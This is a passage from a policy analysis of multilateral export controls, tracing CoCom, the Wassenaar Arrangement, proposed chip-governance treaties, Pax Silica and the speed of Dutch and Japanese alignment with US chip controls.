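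Suppose a member would gain 10 from a forbidden sale but lose 20 if the other members found out and stopped cooperating. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 6, so the member gains by selling. If the institution raises that chance to 60 per cent, the expected loss is 12, and the member is better off not selling. The institution has to make cheating easier to detect, but it doesn't have to punish anyone itself.

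### How CoCom worked

The best historical test is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which Western governments restricted strategic exports to the Soviet Union, China and their allies from 1949 to 1994. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, described its workings for the US Congress. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and the three Benelux countries began operations in Paris on 1 January 1950, and eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. The membership eventually covered all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*

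CoCom never had more than 17 members, all American allies, so it was narrower than most multilateral institutions. But it was a standing body with the same rules for every member. It was not based on a treaty, and perhaps not on any written agreement. Members kept its proceedings secret, partly because publicity might have forced some European governments to withdraw.

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods. The industrial list covered dual-use items such as computers and caused most of the arguments. Its first part named goods that members would not sell to Communist countries without the committee's permission. The second set quantity limits, and the third required members to watch how buyers used the goods and to report the sales. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then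 shrank to 118 by July 1958 as European members pressed for more trade. It had 149 items in 1976.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government, which could take the request to the weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to agree, so each had a veto over the others' sales. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced these figures on what happened to the requests:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
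|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Refusals never exceeded 4 per cent of requests, and the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. These low rates are hard to interpret, because governments had little reason to submit a sale they expected the committee to refuse. They also kept some awkward cases away from the committee. Britain first raised its plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly with other governments. A member could also declare a national interest and go ahead despite a refusal, but one American official counted only about a dozen such cases in 30 years.

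CoCom's rules bound even its strongest member, the United States, to some extent. American exporters accounted for about half of the approved requests in the 1970s, mostly because the United States led the world in computers, so Washington regularly needed its allies' approval. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then changed its mind because France was already supplying similar machines. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that CoCom turned the request down because France had made its sales without asking the committee and had never admitted to them. Cyril Bath complied and lost the order to a competitor whose government had ignored the rule.

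CoCom was also slow, but much of the delay came from Washington. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, with limited extensions. The American review passed through several departments and often took longer. Congressional auditors found that some officials involved did not know the deadlines existed. Allies suspected that the Americans were holding up rival sales on purpose. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) found no evidence that the United States had used the process for commercial advantage.

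After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, members agreed to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions to the general embargo. In 1982 they held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years. They later settled a ten-year argument about computers by lifting controls on weaker models and keeping them on the rest, a compromise that resembles today's performance thresholds for chips. The National Academies' panel concluded that the United States had "no viable alternative" to the multilateral approach, because its allies now made equally advanced products themselves, which US controls on reexports could not reach.

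### The Toshiba-Kongsberg breach

By then CoCom had suffered its most famous failure. The Soviet Union had learned from its American spy ring that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers, so it sought machine tools that could make quieter ones. In 1981 Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Trade of Norway agreed to supply them. Toshiba Machine provided four large milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes, and Kongsberg the computers that guided them. The licence applications described two-axis machines for a civilian site in Leningrad, and Japanese inspectors did not question them. At least some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard.

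Western governments found out only around the end of 1985. According to Japanese officials, an employee of the trading firm that had arranged the deal demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom when he did not get it. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. One of them estimated that regaining its lead in detecting submarines would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion, although Japan disputed the American view of the damage.

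CoCom could not punish anyone, so Norway and Japan acted under their own laws. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade, charged its manager and proposed a stricter export law. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Two top executives of the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, resigned. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions on the firms because it feared that other members would be less willing to take part in CoCom if the United States alone punished breaches. Congress still included sanctions in its 1988 trade act.

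The breach is strong evidence that an institution does not automatically supply information. CoCom relied on national licensing offices to read the forms, and in the late 1980s Norway's had six officials, compared with 488 in the main American office. The common list was more useful after the breach was discovered. Because both countries had adopted it, nobody had to argue about whether such machines should be controlled, and prosecutors could bring charges under domestic law. But heavy American pressure also helped bring about the reforms, so the committee deserves only part of the credit.

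### Why members complied

American aid seems to explain only part of why countries complied with CoCom, though it is the simplest explanation. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. A 1951 law, the Battle Act, threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc, but Washington never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom lasted another 39 years.

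The Office of Technology Assessment's interviews suggest other reasons for a multilateral institution. West German officials thought Japan would be less careful without CoCom. Japan could cite CoCom's list when it did not want to sell something to a Communist neighbour. Officials in West Germany, Japan and France said they would control military technology even without CoCom, but the Office expected European governments to relax their controls on dual-use goods. This suggests CoCom mattered most for dual-use goods, the category that now includes AI chips.

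Lisa Martin (1992) studied the problem more systematically in *Coercive Cooperation*, combining game theory with statistics on 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and four case studies, one of them on high-technology sanctions against the Soviet Union. One country usually leads, and the others are tempted to let it bear the costs. The leader therefore offers them rewards or makes threats, which work only if the others believe it will follow through. Martin concluded that the leader is more believable when it involves an international institution and when it accepts heavy costs itself. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, she explains that both raise the leader's audience costs, which are the damage to its reputation if it went back on its word.

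This complicates the claim that bilateral deals are better at trading chips or tariffs for cooperation. A reward as vague as the one in the Malaysian and Cambodian agreements gives a partner little reason to spend money on inspectors. A promise made in front of many governments would be harder to break. But Martin's statistics may overstate the effect, because governments are more likely to involve an institution when they already mostly agree.

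Michael Mastanduno placed more weight on American leadership. His *Economic Containment* (1992) traced cooperation in CoCom from 1949 to 1990 and found that allies complied more readily when Washington limited the embargo to goods of clear military value and applied the rules consistently. They resisted when it pursued broader economic warfare. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Mastanduno and Jennifer Lind compared CoCom with today's controls on China. They warn that control regimes tend to grow, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. They note that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and strained American alliances, even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are now.

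Martin's and Mastanduno's arguments are compatible, because an institution can make the leader's promises more credible, but members still have to think the controls are worth having. Persuading them would be a serious difficulty for a chip regime aimed at China. Vaughan and Feng (2022) argue in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* that a new CoCom would probably have narrower support and looser controls than the old one, because China is far more important to world trade than the Soviet Union was and poses less of a direct threat to many American allies.

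### What changed with the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with a different purpose. It promotes transparency and restraint in trade in arms and dual-use goods, and its founding text says it is not directed against any state. Its 42 participating states include Russia, formerly CoCom's main target.

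| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | American allies, 17 at most | 42 states, including Russia |
| Target | Communist countries | No named country |
| Changing the list | All members must agree | All members must agree |
| Selling a listed item | All members must agree to an exception | Each member decides for itself |
| Power to punish members | None | None |

The main difference is in the fourth row. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's principle of national discretion, members agree on which goods need a licence, but each decides whether to grant one. They report certain refusals to each other. If a member later approves essentially the same sale of a sensitive dual-use item, it is supposed to tell the others afterwards, but they cannot stop the sale. In the earlier example of the front company, the second office would receive the warning but could still issue the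 licence.

The two bodies therefore both required unanimous agreement, but with nearly opposite results. Any CoCom member could block the export of a listed item by objecting to its sale. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, adding an item to the list requires everyone's agreement, so a single member can block a new control, as Russia has shown. CoCom's members could also block additions, but they had more reason to agree because they shared an opponent.

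Membership is also a poor fit for chips, because it leaves out Taiwan, the home of TSMC. China is outside as well.

### The universal version

China argues for a much broader multilateralism. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. In response, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for all countries to have equal rights and opportunities to develop AI, and for developing countries to have a greater voice.

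The complaint about access predates controls on AI chips. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries. Many developing countries voted for it, and most Western governments voted against. Those who make this complaint can point to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and had their right to peaceful nuclear technology recognised. By contrast, countries without chip industries are asked to help police the chip trade with no guarantee of receiving chips in return.

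China has obvious reasons to object to a coalition that exists to deny it chips, and its own controls on rare earth exports make it hard to treat the objection as one of principle. A universal body could not run the chip controls, since China would have a seat. But the developing countries' argument has practical merit. Chips are often diverted through third countries, where customs officers are more likely to check shipments properly if their governments helped write the rules and benefit from enforcing them. The argument is even stronger for safety standards, which usually benefit from wider membership and which several UN bodies already discuss.

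### Proposals for a treaty on chips

Some researchers have tried to design a regime that grants access to chips as well as denying it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An International AI Agency would set safeguards for developing the most powerful AI systems and check that countries followed them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed these checks.

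Belfield describes four phases. First, governments would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Second, suppliers would record who was responsible for each chip, and auditors would visit a random sample of sites. Third, chips would carry security features that could confirm their location or stop them from working without permission. Fourth, members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

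The location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known site sends the chip a coded question and times the answer:

Maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than about 1,500 kilometres from that server. A slow answer proves little, since network congestion could cause the delay, so the method works only if there are servers near enough to where the chips should be. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because another device could then answer in its place.

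Belfield thinks the AI agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, but argues that the agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in, which the present controls do not. He also acknowledges a common criticism of the NPT, that it unfairly divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter plan, with China as a founding member. It aims to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They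 would also restrict some research, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't join.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion dense operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them would need two years of continuous use to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². The cap would therefore make the ban much harder to evade than the lower limit. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would also depend on intelligence and informants.

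*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" with some of the same parts, plus limits on chip production, identity checks on buyers, and hardware that would cap how much computation a chip could contribute to training.

| Proposal | Who would lead | Main requirement | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | United States and chip-producing allies | Safeguards in return for chips | Registry, random audits, location checks |
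| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, intelligence |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A global regime | No training above an agreed limit | Registry, supply-chain audits, usage records |

All three depend on knowing where the chips are, and the last two also depend on knowing what they are used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that location is easier to verify than use. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. One way to verify use is for a data centre to declare its work and for a verifier to repeat part of it on computers that both sides trust, but rivals would first have to build such a facility. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the mechanisms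 they reviewed needed years of research, although governments could often make up for missing technology by allowing more intrusive inspections.

Any of these regimes would check more than CoCom did. An inspector could have exposed Toshiba's violation by counting the axes on its machines. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable commercial and military sites. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

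### Vetoes are a design choice

A multilateral body's ability to reach agreement seems to depend more on its decision rule than on its number of members. The usual objection to multilateral control is that consensus gives every government a veto, which makes agreement harder as membership grows. If each government independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, 17 governments will agree unanimously 42 per cent of the time, and 42 governments only 12 per cent. Under the same assumptions, a three-quarters majority of the 42 would be almost certain. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence each other.

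According to an early-1980s paper in the CIA's files on CoCom, unanimity strengthened controls that every member supported but let any member obstruct the committee when security and trade interests diverged. The National Academies' panel proposed a compromise in which members would still have to agree unanimously to add an item, because a government that had not accepted a control would not enforce it well. They could remove an item with less than full agreement, so that a single holdout could not preserve controls that the others had stopped taking seriously.

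Other institutions let an action proceed unless enough members vote to block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A chip regime could likewise adopt a technical committee's proposed controls unless a large majority objected. Its founders could also limit who votes. Scher and colleagues invite as many governments as possible to join their proposed agreement, but deliberately keep the number needed to change it small.

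One drawback of majority voting is that outvoted governments may enforce the rules half-heartedly or leave. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It knew Britain would block the embargo in CoCom, so it went to NATO instead. West Germany made its firms cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not stop their sales, and the pipeline opened only about a year late. Avoiding Britain's veto had not secured its cooperation, and a majority vote to control a chipmaking tool would achieve just as little if the country that made the tool were outvoted.

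Voting rules are also much easier to choose at the start than to change later. The Wassenaar Arrangement would need consensus to change its consensus rule, so any member can block the change. Governments that want a different rule would probably have to found a new body and decide whom to invite.

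## The case for a small group of supplier countries

A new body for chip controls could invite only the governments whose firms make advanced chips, memory or chipmaking tools. CSIS (2025) names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as countries that control key chokepoints, so with the United States the group would have about six members. Russia could not veto a new control because it would not be a member.

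The members would also write a single control list, which would close the gaps that separate deals leave. In a group of six, a Japanese minister would hear directly from the Dutch what they had promised, rather than relying on Washington's account as under bilateral deals. Joint action also makes it easier for each government to accept lost sales, since its firms' main rivals lose sales at the same time.

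### Size and coverage

A supplier group has to be large enough to cover the market and small enough to agree. Suppose six countries sell a buyer 100 chipmaking tools a year: 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4. An organiser invites them to join a group, starting with the largest supplier. The group bans sales only if every member agrees, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing. Suppliers outside the group can double their sales to replace the banned tools.

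| Members | Chance that all agree | Buyer's loss if they ban sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 30 | 24 |
| 3 | 73% | 60 | 44 |
| 4 | 66% | 80 | 52 |
| 5 | 59% | 92 | 54 |
| 6 | 53% | 100 | 53 |
| 25 | 7% | 100 | 7 |

The average loss is the chance of agreement multiplied by the loss if the ban goes ahead. It peaks at five members. Adding the sixth supplier would close the last gap, but the risk of its veto lowers the average loss slightly more than its participation raises it. The last row adds 19 countries that make no tools, so they do not affect the buyer's supply, but any of them can block the ban.

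The best group size depends on backfill, the extent to which outsiders replace the tools that members ban. Four members would be best if outsiders could not expand their sales at all, but only the full six would achieve anything if outsiders could replace every banned tool. A determined leader could also hold together a larger group than these figures imply.

Few countries make the items that Washington first restricted, but CSIS warned that the list of producers would grow if the United States widened its chip controls or moved on to other technologies. A group of suppliers also leaves out countries through which traders can divert chips, such as Malaysia, so its members would still need separate arrangements with them.

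### Proposals for a new regime

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the idea momentum. Within months, the United States and its allies had coordinated new export controls on Russia outside the existing regimes. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, wanted to make that cooperation permanent before it faded (Wolf and Weinstein 2022).

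They proposed a regime of "techno-democracies" that would adopt the conventional controls Russia was obstructing. It would also address matters outside the old regimes' mandates, such as China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies and the use of commercial products in human rights abuses. To join, a government would need the legal power to control goods that no existing regime lists, and to restrict particular countries, buyers and uses. It would also have to hire more specialists, align its licensing policy with the other members' and coordinate enforcement. In return, members would lower export barriers among themselves, and the United States would exempt their exports from most of its extraterritorial rules.

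Wolf and Weinstein left open which countries would found the regime. James Lewis of CSIS addressed that question in *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, which drew on the negotiations that produced the Wassenaar Arrangement. He wanted a small membership of countries that make the technology and share political principles, and he thought the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, was the ideal place to launch the regime. He did not expect governments to sign a binding agreement or to give Washington the veto over their sales that it had under CoCom. He recommended a political agreement with shared norms and a common list, like the Missile Technology Control Regime, which also started with a few members.

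The G7 is a convenient starting point but a poor match for the chip industry, because it lacks the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* similarly noted that the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves out the chip industries of Singapore, Israel and Taiwan. It called for a coalition that included such countries and gave members advance notice of exports. Another CSIS report, summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, proposed a separate small regime for each technology. Each group would stay small even as controls extended to more technologies, because a country with no quantum industry, for example, would have no say over controls on quantum computers.

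Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* is the most specific about membership. It proposes a "CoCom 2.0" of six governments that would begin with chipmaking equipment and later cover the rest of the semiconductor supply chain. A piece in C4ISRNET (2024) calls for a stronger arrangement, a treaty among key allies on exports of advanced chips.

Washington already tried a looser design in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on certain emerging technologies. Eleven countries qualified at first, though not every country qualified for all 24 technologies, according to Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The exception works somewhat like a regime without meetings, because a government joins by changing its own rules and no other partner can block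 it.

| Design | Members | How they decide | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein | "Techno-democracies", not named | Members choose items together; no voting rule proposed | National laws, including the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Lewis | Countries that make the technology, starting from the G7 | Consensus on the list, no veto over individual sales | Political agreement |
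| Just Security | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Shared objectives; no voting rule proposed | A new US act, trade agreements and national laws |
| Licence exception of 2024 | Countries with equivalent controls, eleven at first | Washington decides who qualifies | US regulation and each partner's own rules |

The first three designs try to prevent deadlock by having few members rather than by adopting a new voting rule. The lack of such a rule matters less than it seems, because outvoting the Dutch on lithography machines would probably achieve as little as bypassing Britain did in the 1962 pipeline embargo.

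### What would make suppliers join

Just Security recommends that Washington combine rewards with threats. The STRIDE Act, a bill in Congress, would require the State Department to agree on shared objectives with allies and align export controls across the chip supply chain. Trade agreements could supply the rewards. The US agreement with Taiwan, for example, offers Taiwan better access to the American market and requires it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

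The threat would come from a second bill, the MATCH Act. It would direct the Commerce Department to extend US rules to chipmaking equipment from allies that had not matched American restrictions within 240 days. A House committee advanced both bills in April 2026. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that by 3 December Congress was adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, despite strong Dutch and French opposition.

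The Dutch cabinet regards the MATCH Act as an infringement of its sovereignty and fears trouble with China. In April 2026 Beijing gave itself the power to forbid companies operating in China from obeying foreign extraterritorial rules that it considers unjustified. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by following American law. Just Security argues that a common regime would remove the conflict, because ASML would be obeying Dutch law and Washington would not need to extend its own. This is a good argument for an agreement but a weaker one for the MATCH Act. Beijing could still retaliate by withholding minerals, and a government that adopted controls under a 240-day deadline would find it hard to present them as its own choice.

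In CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter doubt that the Netherlands and Japan could simply join a small regime for lithography equipment. They overstate the legal obstacle when they write that neither government can control goods outside the Wassenaar list, since both did so in 2024. Their stronger objection is political. New commitments would need lengthy legislative work at a time when American tariffs and threats against allies had made cooperation unpopular. Even a group of six would need people to negotiate its list, and Benson and Linafelter found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had lost many experienced negotiators, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut staff contact with foreign governments.

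### Pax Silica

The United States leads a new group on AI supply chains, although it did not set the group up as an export control regime. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, leads the initiative. At a January 2026 event transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he put the group's share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity at roughly 76 per cent. He did not say whether that included Taiwan, which was taking part but had not signed.

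The declaration covers minerals, energy, logistics, data centres and AI models as well as chips, but it does not mention export controls by name. In the nearest passage, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government with its existing policy. Elsewhere they "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

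The group grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India and Sweden had joined by spring. Mint names ten more that joined at the June summit: Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, the European Union, Panama, Argentina, El Salvador, Chile, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, while 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

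The Netherlands was the most valuable addition for chip controls. It had attended the launch but waited to sign with its European partners, and it joined on 23 June, the same day as the European Commission. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Dutch trade minister had travelled to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. The older machines that the bill would keep from China accounted for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue that year. The Dutch cabinet hoped that appearing to be a reliable partner would help persuade Congress that existing Dutch restrictions were enough.

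The government with the most control over chipmaking tools joined the declaration partly to avoid tighter export restrictions on them. The declaration did not require such restrictions, so joining was consistent with that aim. Membership is therefore poor evidence that the suppliers agree on what to withhold from China.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica moved closer to addressing export controls on 15 November 2026, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg had said in January that members needed to agree on what counted as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He said he did not want to learn from a headline that a foreign military had bought a partner's biggest port.

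The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full, defines both terms. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that are essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. They qualify if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. They also qualify if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the signatories' economic or national security.

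Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that those supply chains, and the signatories' security and essential services, depend on. Examples include ports, transport, communications, energy and the digital platforms that coordinate them. A system is critical if disruption, hostile control or exposure of the data passing through it would cause significant harm.

These definitions depend on consequences rather than on the measurements used in a control list. An exporter can work out whether a chip's TPP exceeds 4,800, but no data sheet lists the "undue economic leverage" that a buyer would gain from it. Two governments could apply the definition in good faith and reach opposite answers about the same chip. The declaration also does not specify who counts as a hostile actor, and it does not name China.

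The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the announcement proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

None of the five groups is specifically about export licensing, although the third or the fifth could take it up. Three days later the groups were still only proposals, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's report *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Participants had discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months.

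Almost everything else remains voluntary. The declaration does not oblige a signatory to control an item, refuse a licence, share information about refusals or meet a deadline. It has no voting rule and no procedure for dealing with a signatory that ignores it. It also contains no joint list of critical technologies and no commitment to write one, although Mint, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the signatories had agreed to build such a list. That may be what officials intend.

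Mint also reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that any of them has. Their absence matters more than most other members' would. Of the six governments in Just Security's proposed regime, only the United States, Japan and South Korea have clearly signed. The ten signatories therefore do not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

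### From seven members to twenty-five

Pax Silica has grown without a veto problem so far, because its members make no joint decisions that one of them could block. Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration without waiting for the rest. Helberg described the plan for joint projects as "flexible and plurilateral, not multilateral". A few countries would run a pilot, and the whole group could adopt what worked.

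The difficulty would return if all 25 tried to write a control list by consensus. Argentina and Kazakhstan have minerals and Panama has a canal, but none of them could sell China an advanced lithography machine. Like the 19 extra countries in the table, they could veto controls on these machines without having any to withhold.

These Pax Silica members are suppliers too, though, when the goal is to build supply chains. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* observes that Washington seems to choose members for particular capabilities, such as Australian minerals, Gulf capital and energy, or Swedish network equipment. In the spring, it described the group as too narrow, because Australia and India could not meet the group's mineral needs alone. The membership suits an initiative that aims to secure many inputs, but it is too broad for denying a few products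 to China, which requires far fewer members.

Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that it excludes Canada and Mexico. Bean reports these complaints in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but still considers it the plurilateral initiative best placed to maintain American technological leadership. He argues that combining a common declaration with individual bilateral agreements lets Washington use each partner's strengths. However, the bilateral agreements need not match, so this approach has the same weakness as separate deals.

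Bean concedes that there were few tangible results after the June summit. One, a pilot project to modernise ports and customs in Panama, could help export controls because real-time cargo tracking might help officials follow AI chips. He wants firm investments and projects by the group's first anniversary in December 2026, but his suggested milestones do not include a common export control.

Helberg answered the charge of American dominance by saying that somebody has to lead, that other countries want Washington involved, and that most of the supply chain's final customers are American companies. Those are reasons for the United States to convene the group, but they don't show that partners will accept losses for it. Lewis had warned that preserving American technological dominance was not a shared problem to build a regime around. He recalled that Washington had asked Dutch, Norwegian and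 German officials to chair the main Wassenaar negotiations, although everyone knew the initiative was American. Helberg, by contrast, described Pax Silica as "an America strategy" and said that the United States was involved in everything.

A smaller group could still form inside Pax Silica. The three main suppliers of chipmaking tools, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, are all members, and they reached an understanding on equipment in 2023 without a charter or a secretariat. They could agree on a technical list, invite Germany and South Korea, and deal with Taiwan through its trade agreement with Washington. The other members would not need to vote on it. But the Dutch would have to support tighter controls, and in 2026 they were lobbying against them.

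## How quickly each route has changed control lists

The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment is the main evidence that deals among a few governments are fast. One way to test this is to count the months between an American rule and the day a matching foreign rule takes effect. An announcement alone changes little, because exporters can keep shipping until the rule applies.

The United States can change its own controls almost immediately because the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. Its latest chip rule took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 18 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

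### The Netherlands and Japan

The United States announced its first chip controls on 7 October 2022 without any partners. Kilcrease wrote in War on the Rocks soon afterwards that early estimates of how soon others would follow had proved "wildly optimistic". Even so, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding by 27 January 2023, less than four months after the announcement, though they did not publish its terms. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, nine and a half months after the American announcement, and the Dutch controls followed on 1 September, almost eleven months after it.

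The Dutch needed a new control because the existing list missed an important class of machine. The EU's common list contains a Wassenaar entry for lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) reprints the formula for the second test:

Minimum resolvable feature size = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

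The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines, which project the pattern through a film of water, use light of exactly 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. So:

193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50

Neither test therefore covers these machines. But chipmakers can use them to print features finer than 50 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times, which makes them useful for producing advanced chips.

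Chinese customers bought heavily before the new rules applied. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Stockpiling probably explains only part of the increase. ASML said it was filling old orders after customers elsewhere had postponed theirs, and many of the machines were for older types of chip. The Dutch government also let ASML ship some newly restricted machines until the end of 2023, so shipments of those models stopped almost fifteen months after the American rule.

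A second round also took almost eleven months. In October 2023 the United States used its extraterritorial rules to restrict two older immersion lithography models, and the Netherlands brought them under its own licensing on 7 September 2024.

Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, judged the three-country alignment a political success and credited it to persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill Washington had built up through cooperation on Russia. A government without that goodwill might have needed much longer to get the same deal.

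The partners also adopted fewer restrictions than Washington had. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when no American product is involved. Kilcrease notes that Japan and the Netherlands never barred their own citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories. Those citizens could therefore still service lithography machines there, which need regular maintenance.

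Dutch law bans technical assistance for goods outside the EU's common list only when the work is connected with weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). An engineer who repairs a machine in a commercial chip factory would not break that ban, but might still need a licence for software or technical information, because the Dutch national list covers both.

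Kilcrease had preferred a deal with gaps to no deal. By that standard the 2023 understanding did well, although servicing is a large gap.

### What allies' laws allowed

Soon after the first American controls, Kilcrease expected other countries' laws to be a serious obstacle. She wrote in War on the Rocks that law and habit limited these countries to controls agreed in the multilateral regimes. She thought they might stretch their "catch-all" powers over goods with uses in weapons of mass destruction, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

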